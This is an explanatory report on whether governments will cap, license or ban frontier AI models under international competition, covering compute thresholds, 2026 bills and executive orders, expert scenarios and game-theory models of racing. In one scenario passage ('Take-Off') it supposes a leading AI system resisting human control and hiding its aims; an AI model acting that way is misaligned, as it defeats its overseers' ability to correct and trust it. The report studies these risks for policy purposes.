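# Will governments restrict the development of ever larger AI models? Safety rules under international competition

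## What restricting AI development means

A government restricts AI development when it bans developers from building or releasing certain models, limits how large a model they may build, or requires them to get permission first. Since 2023, researchers, legislators and some heads of AI companies have called for limits on the largest models, mostly out of concern about accidents, misuse or a loss of human control. The main obstacle is international competition. A few companies, most of them American, build the most advanced models, Chinese firms are not far behind, and each state has reason to fear that limiting its own industry would let another state take the lead. The debate involves three separate questions: whether governments should impose such limits, whether they could make them work, and whether they are likely to try. People who agree on one of these often disagree on the others.

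### Frontier models and training compute

The models in question are foundation models, large neural networks that developers train on very broad data, mainly text, and that can then serve many purposes. Training usually starts with the network predicting the next word, or part of a word, in a stretch of text. The training process then adjusts the network's internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) to make its predictions slightly better. Repeating this over an enormous body of text produces a system that can answer questions, translate and write code.

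A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was at the frontier in March 2023 and is now far behind it. Definitions differ in a way that matters for law. *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), a foresight study by GO-Science, the British government's science office, defines the term by capability alone. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) limits it to models that could also have capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety, such as letting a non-expert make a biological weapon. The definition includes "could" because many of the precautions the paper recommends have to begin before anyone knows what a model can do.

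Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It rises with the number of parameters and the amount of data. Developers have found that performance improves fairly regularly when they increase compute, parameters and data together, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. GO-Science says that bigger models have generally been more capable, though the gains have not always followed a regular pattern. Researchers disagree about how surprising the gains can be. Some report that certain abilities, such as arithmetic, are absent in smaller models and appear above a certain size. Others attribute these abilities to models following instructions or matching patterns in their training data. Either way, nobody can predict very precisely what a larger training run will produce, which is a large part of both the case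 for restricting such runs and the difficulty of writing the rule.

A rule needs a trigger that officials can check before any harm occurs. The usual choice is training compute, because developers have to plan for it before training begins. A compute threshold is the amount above which a legal duty or prohibition applies. One figure that recurs in laws and bills is 10^25 operations, a one followed by 25 zeros. Compute is a rough guide to danger. Anderljung and colleagues, who suggested it as a first way to identify frontier models, warned that better data and new algorithms can also produce leading performance, and they considered their own definition too imprecise for regulators to use.

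Control over a trained model depends on who has its weights. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets customers use the model through an app or a programming interface. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and modify. The term "open-source" is narrower in the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, which requires the developer to release the model under a free and open licence and publish its parameters, its architecture and information on its use. Elsewhere people use the term loosely. Anderljung and colleagues, for instance, apply it to any model freely available online, even if its licence limits what users may do with it.

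Openness alone is a weak indicator of risk. *Beyond the binary*, a study from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, found that among the ten most downloaded open-weight text models, some were about 400 times larger than others. Developers cannot take back any open-weight model after release, because copies of the weights circulate indefinitely. Users can also train away the built-in protections.

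### Where a state can act

A state can act while a developer is building a model, when the developer releases it, or once people are using it.

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, describes a regime that would apply almost entirely to development. It would prohibit training runs above a compute threshold, move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track chip production to ensure that new chips go only to those centres. People could continue to use existing systems. The regime would extend to use only if catastrophically dangerous systems already existed. It would then detect forbidden work, such as designing biological weapons, or check that chips run only approved models.

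The American executive order of 2 June 2026 applies to the release of AI models. According to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, participating developers give the government access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.

A company can use a finished model internally for months before releasing it, including to help build its successor. A rule that applied only at release would not cover this use. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wants the law to cover it. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reported his proposal that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a frontier model to train later ones. Open-weight models raise the opposite problem, because the state has little control over how they are used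 after release. A government that worries about misuse therefore has to act before the weights are published.

### Five levels of intervention

Measures also differ in how much they take out of the developer's hands. From the lightest to the heaviest:

1. Disclosure: developers must tell a regulator what they are doing, for example by registering a large training run.
2. Safeguards: developers must take precautions but remain free to proceed, for example by testing a model for dangerous capabilities and reporting serious incidents.
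3. Prior approval: developers may not go ahead until an authority agrees, for example by granting a licence to release a frontier model.
4. A cap or pause: developers may not pass a set limit, either for a time or until the rule changes, for example a ceiling on the compute of any single training run.
5. A ban: a whole kind of system is off limits, for example superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that outperforms humans across nearly all cognitive tasks.

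In this report, "restriction" means only prior approval, caps and pauses, and bans. Disclosure and safeguards can be expensive and can slow a company down, but the company still decides whether to build or release a model. Some safeguards are close to prior approval. In June 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory testing of the most powerful models by a federal body before release, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. Such testing is a safeguard if the developer may release the model whatever the result, but it becomes prior approval if a failed test can block the release.

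Caps and pauses can take several forms. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) distinguishes a cap on the operations a developer may use in a given period from a cap on the hardware it may hold. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) includes a moratorium on making new AI chips. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares several rules for slowing a leading laboratory, including a pause under which all compute serves customers and another under which the compute freed from capability research goes to safety research. It also considers requiring minimum shares of compute for particular uses. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives the example of 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for published safety research, which amounts to a severe cap because it leaves only 5 percent for making models more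 capable. The regulator would have to observe something different under each rule. To enforce minimum shares, it would need to know what every block of compute is for, which is much harder than seeing whether a large training run is under way.

How long a restriction lasts also matters. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) defends a halt lasting decades because even five years might not be enough. A halt that long is hard to tell from a ban, at least for people now working in the industry.

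A single bill can combine several levels of restriction. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, would require developers of qualifying models to obtain government authorisation, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. It would also pause work on systems trained with at least 10^25 operations until a new federal department had staff and safety rules in place, and it would permanently prohibit superintelligence. The bill defines superintelligence more broadly than usual. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the term covers any AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, and also any AI that can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, even if it doesn't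 surpass those abilities.

Much disagreement about whether governments "restrict AI" comes from mixing the levels, as with the June 2026 order. Its text rules out using it to authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting, as National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* stresses. Mondaq agreed that the order does not make approval mandatory, but thought it was intended to achieve a similar result through voluntary participation. By October, Conner (2026) was calling the administration's framework a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. These writers disagree little about the text. Under the definitions used here, the order is not a restriction, because developers may decline to take part. Conner's label would be fair if developers in practice dare not decline, but showing that requires evidence of how they behave.

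Amodei's position is easy to misread in the same way, because he rejects a general pause but supports a conditional cap, which counts as restriction in the sense used here. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but it also proposes legislation that would block the training or deployment of models past certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which appeared on the same day, 30 November 2026, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people and asks other leading developers to join in. Such an agreement could bind companies quite tightly, but it would be a restriction by the state only if it were backed by law.

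### Safety, security and the race

Governments limit AI for two reasons. One is safety, which means preventing accidents, misuse or loss of control, whoever builds the system. The other is security, which means denying a capability to a rival. US controls on exporting advanced chips to China are the standard example of a security restriction. They leave American developers free to train models as large as they like, so they are weak evidence that the government would restrict its own developers.

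A measure's official label does not always match its motive. Governments often classify protection against AI-assisted hacking as national security, although much of it concerns misuse by criminals and so belongs under safety. Some measures serve both purposes. For example, better protection of a model's weights keeps them from both foreign governments and terrorist groups.

Amodei wants both safety rules at home and a block on shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China, because a secure lead would give American companies room to go carefully. President Trump, by contrast, has cited the risk that China will catch up as an argument for lighter rules (InfoCom, *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων*, 2026).

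Race dynamics underlie both positions. Each competitor is under pressure to give up caution because it expects rivals to move ahead if it slows. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 and later gave the competitive disadvantage of pausing as a reason for common standards, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

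### The letter of March 2023

The question became public with the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, governments were to "step in and institute a moratorium". Yoshua Bengio, the founder of the Quebec research institute Mila and one of the best-known scientists in the field, also signed (Mila, *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*). The letter's page now shows 31,810 signatures.

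The letter explicitly asked for a step back from the race to ever larger and less predictable models, not a pause on AI development in general. Laboratories and outside experts were to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, which independent auditors would then oversee. The letter quoted a recent OpenAI statement that it might at some point be important for leading developers to limit the growth of compute, and added, "That point is now." It listed human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research (experiments that can make pathogens more dangerous) and eugenics as precedents for holding back a technology.

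The letter gave no way to measure whether a model was "more powerful than GPT-4", so a government that wanted to impose the moratorium would first have had to decide what to count. The 2026 bill uses a figure of 10^25 operations.

No government imposed the moratorium, and developers went on training larger models. By January 2024, industry experts were telling GO-Science to expect the next generation of models to be trained with ten times the compute of the current one. Meanwhile, policy work focused mostly on the lighter levels of restriction. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues, who included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, proposed safety standards and reporting duties, and treated licensing as one option for enforcing them.

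In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a Statement on Superintelligence. The 2023 letter had asked for a pause on training more powerful AI systems, whereas the statement calls for a prohibition, but only on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it. The statement has 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as the 2023 letter. A year later the Sanders and Casar bill proposed both a pause and a prohibition in Congress.

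Some developers have already slowed down voluntarily. Besides OpenAI's pause in September 2026, Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Casar, whose own bill was still in committee, answered Amodei's essay with "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

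## Why experts expected governments not to restrict

Experts who looked ahead to 2030 and 2035 mostly expected AI rules to differ between countries and to lag behind the technology. These views come from a set of scenarios that GO-Science developed in 2023 and updated in 2026, and from a survey that the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, published in 2026. Neither reported whether experts expected any state to cap, license or ban the largest models. The view that governments would not restrict such models is therefore partly an inference. If states cannot agree on standards and regulators cannot keep up, a hard limit on the leading companies looks unlikely.

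### What the British scenarios assumed

GO-Science wrote its first set quickly for the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023, and published it in April 2025. More than 70 people from universities, industry and government contributed. The outside advisers included Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and a researcher at Anthropic.

The team started from 27 uncertainties about AI and sorted them into five groups: capability, access, safety, use and geopolitics. It gave each group two extreme outcomes for 2030, which made 32 combinations, and removed the incoherent ones, leaving 13. The experts then voted for five final scenarios that were diverse and interesting, so the vote is weak evidence of which future they thought most likely.

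A government limit on large models would belong under the heading of access, which also covers "constraints" on AI. GO-Science mostly discusses physical and commercial constraints there, such as chip shortages, energy costs, a lack of good training data and copyright lawsuits, and does not mention a legal limit on model size. When the office later took the scenarios to members of the public, it had to add regulations and laws to this heading because the original version left no room to discuss them. GO-Science mentions prior approval only in its discussion of safety, where it leaves open whether developers might one day have to pass rigorous evaluations before deployment.

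The experts thought that wide access to open-source models would come with weaker safety, partly because scattered developers are harder to regulate, and that states would struggle to cooperate if access was uncontrolled. In one scenario, "Unpredictable Advanced AI", open-source developers in the late 2020s combine several narrow systems into highly capable agents that need less compute than the big laboratories' models. The laboratories catch up within weeks, but by then criminals and hostile states have the tools too. GO-Science asks whether rules aimed at the original developers would be enough, given that others will adapt the systems after release.

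The report also lists ten "wildcards", radical outcomes it describes as possible but not likely by 2030. They include superintelligence and a leak of the leading companies' models, but not a state cap or ban. Development slows in only one wildcard, because companies use patents and copyright to protect their market position. In another, states impose export controls on each other and disregard safety while they build up their capabilities. The absence of a ban is weak evidence, because the list was meant to give policymakers some shocks to test their plans against.

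GO-Science comes closest to a prediction in a table of example shocks. It lists universal support for industry safety standards among the things "we don't expect to happen", and checks and guardrails agreed between government and the leading laboratories among the policies it expects to work. So the officials expected some safeguards, but no worldwide agreement on them. A worldwide cap would require more of states than common standards, so it should be even less likely. The table does not cover whether one country might impose a cap alone.

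Both entries reappear unchanged in *AI Scenarios 2030*, which GO-Science published on 15 June 2026 with the AI Security Institute and the British science ministry. The update forecasts continued global competition, with spheres of influence led by the United States and China. It also describes arms-race dynamics as already visible, whereas in 2023 the experts found it plausible that highly capable systems could set off an arms race.

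The update is more hopeful in one respect. Both sets score each scenario for global cooperation from 1 to 5. No scenario in the first set scored above 3, but one in the update, "Augmented Growth", scores 5. In it, dangerous incidents push the EU, Britain, the United States and other allies to agree on safety standards for the most capable systems, though compliance is partial and hard to confirm. A score of 5 means that nations share standards but remain rivals, so even the most cooperative future that GO-Science describes does not include a common limit on development.

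Both sets of scenarios leave out new UK policy by design, so that civil servants can test their own proposals against each future. Neither set is therefore a forecast that states will not act. The first report calls it "implausible" that the British government would do nothing before 2030, and the update does not assess how likely each scenario is. All five scenarios in the update start from largely unrestricted development, with the stated assumption that regulation and public backlash have not prevented the events described. Even in the two scenarios where progress slows after 2028, the causes are limited compute, poor data, the limits of current model designs or a conflict that disrupts the supply of chips.

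### What foreign policy experts predicted

The CFR survey comes closer to a forecast, because it asked 350 foreign policy experts what they expected of the world in 2035. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that more than 80 percent expected AI governance to be fragmented. Only 5 percent expected domestic institutions, such as regulators and courts, to keep up with the pace of development. The respondents thought a binding agreement was most likely to come from a deal between the United States and China, which Brandt and Segal consider unlikely.

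The experts split almost evenly on who will be able to build frontier AI. About 46 percent expected the ability to stay with a few actors, and 54 percent expected it to spread to dozens of states and other groups. Brandt and Segal trace the split to two views of the technology. If performance keeps depending on ever more data and computing power, frontier models will remain too expensive for most to build, but a breakthrough could make them small and cheap enough for many. The number of developers matters for restriction because a government can watch a handful of companies with huge data centres much more easily than hundreds of small developers.

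These figures are shares of respondents, so "80 percent" means that four in five expected fragmentation, not that it has an 80 percent chance of happening. Brandt and Segal do not explain how CFR chose the respondents or how many declined to take part. Foreign policy specialists may also give more weight to rivalry between states than, say, engineers or competition lawyers would.

The experts' answers do not rule out restriction either. If one country capped its largest models and the others did not, the result would be the fragmented governance the experts predicted. A regulator that cannot keep up with the technology might find a blunt cap attractive, since it requires less technical judgement than deciding on each new model separately.

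The finding most favourable to restriction is that more than 70 percent of the experts named a serious AI accident as the most likely trigger for change. In "Augmented Growth", cooperation also comes after harm. On this evidence, many experts expected governments to do little until something went badly wrong. The published takeaways do not cover what governments would do after that.

### Five reasons for the expectation

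Neither exercise directly explains why governments would not restrict AI development, but together they contain material for five reasons. Only the fear of losing to a rival state depends entirely on international competition, though competition strengthens most of the other four.

**Fear of losing to a rival.** A government that limits its own developers may let a state it distrusts take the lead. The update's most extreme scenario, "Take-Off", illustrates this fear. In it, American systems outperform human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and China is close behind. Some people worry that the leading system is resisting human control, but others dismiss their concerns because of the pressure of the race and because the system is good at hiding its aims. States behave more recklessly because even a small lead in capability could leave an adversary defenceless against cyberattack.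 This reason not to restrict would disappear if there were no rival, or if the rival were known to be years behind.

**Economic stakes.** GO-Science expects AI to become the main source of Britain's continued productivity growth. Investors have committed enormous sums, and outside funding for AI companies grew by more than 200 percent in 2025. A government that capped development would give up some economic growth, along with possible advances in medicine and energy. It would lose these benefits even if no other country had an AI industry. International competition adds the worry that investment would move abroad.

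Economic concerns could also lead governments to restrict AI. In the "Transformation Economy" scenario, AI pushes British unemployment to recession levels while most of the profits go overseas. AI becomes the decisive political issue, and populist parties campaign against its use. A government in that position might gain votes by restricting AI, though its voters would be more concerned about jobs than about safety.

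**Disputed evidence of danger.** Even without international competition, governments would find it hard to justify stopping a product before anyone has shown that it is dangerous. In 2023 GO-Science reported that many experts thought AI was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe that threatened humanity's survival, and wanted more attention paid to the harms it was already causing. Researchers also had no agreed way to measure whether a model had dangerous characteristics, and they could not test a general-purpose model in every situation where people might use it.

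This reason has probably weakened since. One of the update's key findings is that AI could cause serious and potentially existential harm without government intervention. The update still predicts that competition will continue, which suggests that doubt about the danger was not the only obstacle to cooperation. Testing has not become easier either, because more capable models are harder to evaluate.

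**Industry influence.** Three quarters of the CFR respondents expected non-state actors to gain leverage over states by 2035, and almost 70 percent expected AI laboratories to be the most powerful of those actors. One of their main concerns was regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to oversee. Brandt and Segal think the shift has already begun, citing the G7 summit of June 2026, where the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Mistral joined world leaders to discuss AI governance.

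Companies lobby in every industry, so lobbying could keep governments from restricting AI even without an international race, but a race gives companies a persuasive argument. Their influence does not always work against restriction, since OpenAI and Amodei have asked for binding rules. Regulatory capture could then mean rules that suit the largest companies and keep out smaller ones.

Developers cannot take back a model's weights once they have published them, so a limit on a published model is difficult to enforce, with or without rival states. GO-Science estimates that an open-weight model now matches the best closed models about three months after their release. Rivalry does affect how many open-weight models exist, since Chinese companies have regularly released them and the US government's AI Action Plan encourages American companies to do the same.

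A cap on training would largely avoid this difficulty. Racing also doesn't always lead to openness. In "Take-Off", leading developers stop publishing their model weights, partly to protect them and partly to reduce misuse, and a partnership between the US government and the leading companies decides who gets access to the most advanced systems.

### Wanting a limit and expecting one

Experts who predict that governments will not restrict AI may still want them to do more. Most of the experts consulted in 2023 for the British scenarios thought that governments would have to intervene to reduce the risks, even though the report described global unity around safety standards as unlikely. This does not prove that most of them wanted a cap, because intervention can mean safeguards as well as restriction.

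Members of the public were closer to asking for restriction. GO-Science commissioned workshops with 32 people in three places and asked them to weigh safety, capability, use and constraints against one another. Constraints were things that could slow AI development, such as stricter regulation and more limited access to data and powerful computers. The participants put safety first and saw constraints as a way to achieve it. Of the five scenarios, they preferred "AI Disappoints", in which progress is slow, and some said they would accept wasted investment for lower risk. The group was small and the scenarios deliberately emphasised what could go wrong, so the result can't be taken to represent British opinion as a whole. The update reports strong public support in Britain for regulating AI, but regulation is a broader term than restriction.

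People who campaign for limits do not necessarily expect governments to impose them. Signing the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, for example, shows that someone wanted a pause, but not whether they expected one.

Amodei argues against a general pause with both a prediction (it is infeasible) and a preference (it is undesirable), and different evidence bears on each. If inspectors could reliably check that China was keeping to a pause, someone who had opposed it only as infeasible should change their mind, but someone who thinks it would cause too many deaths by delaying medicine would still oppose it.

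### Whether the forecast can fulfil itself

A forecast can help bring about what it predicts if decision-makers act on it. This danger is greatest where states fear one another. A government that doesn't restrict AI because it expects its rivals not to will look for evidence of their intentions, including expert opinion. If experts in every capital say that nobody will restrict AI, they turn out to be right because each government then has less reason to go first.

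Expectations can also narrow what officials consider. Britain's health ministry adapted the 2026 scenarios for its own planning, treating highly capable AI as a baseline. Its strategic question was how the UK would deploy, govern and capture value from advanced AI, not whether such AI would exist. That is sensible for a health ministry, which has no power over American laboratories. But GO-Science wants the scenarios to serve as a common starting point across government. If the departments with some influence over AI policy also adopted this baseline, nobody would be examining whether to limit development.

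The scenarios also include backcasting, an exercise that works against this. Officials choose the future they want and then work backwards to find the steps that would lead there. A restriction could be one of those steps. An alarming forecast can also help prevent what it predicts, if a government that expects a serious accident prepares a law in advance. But the government could equally respond to the same forecast by waiting for the accident.

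The strength of these effects is unknown. GO-Science reports that departments across government have used the scenarios widely, but offers no evidence that this changed a decision about restricting AI. In principle, the fear of losing to rivals could weaken quite quickly if there were a credible sign that they were ready to accept limits, because that fear rests on beliefs about what others will do. A change in expectations would not, however, remove the copies of published model weights that people have already downloaded.

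## How competition between states discourages restriction

A government can want everyone to slow down and still refuse to restrict its own developers, because it expects its rivals to carry on. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, helps show when this reasoning holds. Whether it holds depends largely on how dangerous each state thinks the race is.

### A game between two states

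Suppose two states each decide once, at the same time, whether to restrict their frontier developers or race. A state gets 10 if it leads alone, 5 if the two are level and 0 if it falls behind. If either state races, each also loses C, the expected damage from a catastrophe, because an accident with a very powerful system could harm both. The figures are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

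| What happens | Payoff to the state if C = 3 | Payoff to the state if C = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| It races and its rival holds back | 7 | 4 |
| Both hold back | 5 | 5 |
| Both race | 2 | −1 |
| It holds back and its rival races | −3 | −6 |

With C = 3, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 7 instead of 5 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of −3 if the rival races. Both states therefore race and get 2 each, although they would have had 5 each if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back would not help much, because each state would gain by breaking it.

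With C = 6, a state whose rival holds back gets 5 by also holding back and 4 by racing. Joint restraint is now stable, since neither state gains by leaving it. But joint racing is stable too, because a state that stopped alone would drop from −1 to −6. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. Each state would prefer that both hold back, but will hold back only if it believes the other will.

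The switch comes at C = 5, the difference in payoff between leading alone and being level. The prizes for winning stay the same, but the change in perceived danger changes the problem diplomats have to solve. When C is below 5, they have to change what states want, for instance by punishing any state that races. When C is above 5, they have to convince each state that the other will hold back too.

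C also affects how confident a state must be that its rival will hold back. In this game, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is greater than 5 divided by C. That threshold is 83 percent at C = 6, which is a lot of confidence for adversaries to have in each other, and 50 percent at C = 10. However high C is, both states may still race. A state that is certain its rival will race loses C from the catastrophe whatever it does, so it should race too, because being level is still better than being behind.

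Both states also have to see the danger. If one estimates C at 6 and the other at 3, the second will race whatever the first does, and the first will race too if it knows this.

### Which game the real race resembles

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race to build superintelligence is a trust dilemma. People who want the United States to race, they write, usually assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. They argue that if both assumptions are true, a race risks a war between great powers as well as a loss of control, so a state that wants to survive should prefer joint restraint.

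C combines the probability of a catastrophe with its severity, so different combinations of the two can give the same value. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calculates how probable a catastrophe must be before joint restraint becomes stable. The threshold is 50 percent if a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10 percent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. The threshold does not depend on how bad it is to lose the race. The same is true of the two-state game, although a worse outcome for the loser does raise the amount of trust a state needs.

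Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), of the American research organisation RAND, are more cautious in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Their game is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking on most tasks that matter to an economy or an army. They conclude that states are likely to accelerate development when the advantage of coming first exceeds the perceived risk. When the risk is greater, states may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), similarly finds that conditions for cooperation could appear once the model includes risks that build up over time.

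*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the most pessimistic conclusion. In its model, the players race however large the shared catastrophe is, because the prospect of coming second makes waiting less valuable. Investors normally delay an irreversible decision when a mistake would be very costly, and many people expect states facing a large enough disaster to do the same.

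States can avoid a race under some assumptions. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows one state to be ahead of the other and varies both the winner's advantage and how predictable the race is. The paper assumes that a state that races takes a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, and that a state that pauses takes none. For evenly matched states in a fairly predictable, winner-takes-all race, racing is the only stable outcome in its model if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and about 8.9, joint pausing and joint racing are both stable. Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does. If the winner's advantage is 30 percent smaller, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

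Pausing alone can make sense here because the state that pauses keeps some chance of winning, about 18 percent when the states are evenly matched, and a system it built would be safe. When one state is far ahead, it is more willing to pause and so might be easier to persuade. The state behind is less willing, because racing is its only real chance to catch up.

Even when both states pause in this model, however, one of them always ends up with safely built superintelligence, so the pause is closer to very careful development than to a ban. Abraham and colleagues also assume that exactly one country will develop AGI, and they let each country choose only between a normal and an accelerated pace. We can therefore learn little from either result about a state that would give up the technology altogether. The paper by Roussel and colleagues is also a preprint, and two of its seven authors work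 at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

The two-state game also has only one round, whereas real governments watch one another and respond. It assumes that a state can tell whether its rival has held back, which in practice requires verification. It omits the middle option of continuing development with better safeguards, which many governments would probably choose. It has only two players, but Roussel and colleagues expect a pause to become harder as more states gain the ability to build superintelligence. They also point out that a state is not a single decision-maker. The United States holds a presidential election every four years, and a policy whose benefits come after the next election may not appeal to the party in power.

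### Racing to the Precipice

States and companies can cut safety work a little at a time, and they rarely make a single choice between racing and stopping. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents the best-known model of these gradual cuts. It describes teams, which can stand for laboratories or countries.

Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind which team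 succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When µ is high, skill matters much more than cutting corners.

When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway in one case out of n, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε. The gain and loss balance when safety, s, equals µ/(e × n), or at complete safety if that figure is 1 or more. Safety therefore falls with more teams (n) or more enmity (e), and rises when skill matters more (µ).

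Armstrong and colleagues then compare this with teams that know only their own capability and teams that know everyone's. At maximum enmity and with µ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Their own only | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

The researchers were surprised that knowing more about rivals can make a race more dangerous. Knowing that a rival is close behind gives the leading team a strong reason to cut safety that it would otherwise lack. With full information, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so a team with a narrow lead takes very little care. But when enmity is low and skill counts for little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than to know only their own.

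Adding teams can lower the danger when teams know only their own capability, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. At e = 0.5 and µ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7 to 4.0 percent. Reducing enmity lowers the risk in every version. With five teams, µ = 2 and no information, halving e cuts the risk from 60 to 20 percent.

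This suggests that better intelligence about a rival's progress could make both states less careful. But secrecy makes it harder to build trust, as Armstrong and colleagues admit. Ideally, inspectors would confirm that a state was keeping to a limit without revealing how close it was to the next breakthrough.

In the model, no team can decline to build, so a ban is again not among the choices. A disaster is also never worse for a team than defeat by its most hated rival. Governments that fear extinction would weigh those two outcomes very differently, and would presumably take fewer risks than the teams do.

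### What makes cooperation easier

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, identified five conditions that would lead competing AI companies to develop their systems responsibly. Each has a counterpart in the two-state game. A player is more willing to cooperate if it trusts the other to do so, if it gains a lot from joint restraint, if it loses little by holding back alone, if it gains little by racing alone, or if both racing would be very bad for everyone.

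A higher C satisfies the last two conditions but makes the third worse, because a state that holds back alone suffers C as well as the defeat. Fear of catastrophe therefore cannot guarantee restraint by itself, but changing the other conditions can help. If the states agreed to share the benefits of safer AI, so that joint restraint was worth 8 instead of 5, it would be stable even at C = 3. If falling behind were worth 4 instead of 0, the trust needed at C = 6 would drop from 83 to 50 percent. A state might get this protection from an agreement that let it resume development quickly once it found a rival cheating.

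Repeated dealings usually make cooperation easier, because each side can reward cooperation and punish betrayal. Askell and colleagues warn that trust can also unravel, because once one side visibly trusts less, the other has reason to do the same. If AI advances very quickly, there may be no time for repeated dealings, and the situation becomes closer to a single round.

They also ask why drug companies, which gain a lot by being first, don't keep cutting safety to get ahead of each other. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and market pressure make unsafe products expensive. A government can put the same pressure on AI companies under its jurisdiction, but no higher authority can put it on the United States and China.

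Companies can feel the same pressure when no government restrains their competitors. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This closely matches Armstrong and colleagues' prediction that when a leader knows its rivals' capabilities, its caution depends on how far ahead it is.

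The case fits the theory, but rivalry may not have been the only motive, since a company also has commercial reasons to keep its options open. The change also did not end voluntary delays, as Anthropic still postponed its next training run later in 2026. Companies may accept a delay of a few weeks but reject an open-ended pause, because a short delay sets them back much less.

An agreement among competing companies to pause development could also count as an illegal restriction of output. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that even an unfounded fear of American antitrust law may deter such agreements, and proposes legal safe harbours for them. Governments do not face this legal risk when they sign a treaty, and they can impose the same pause on all their companies at once.

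### Regulatory competition and the Brussels effect

Friendly states compete as well. Britain and France are allies, but both want AI companies, data centres and investors. Regulatory competition occurs when a jurisdiction adjusts its rules to attract or keep an industry that could locate elsewhere. The motive is mostly economic, so this competition could continue even if the United States and China settled their rivalry.

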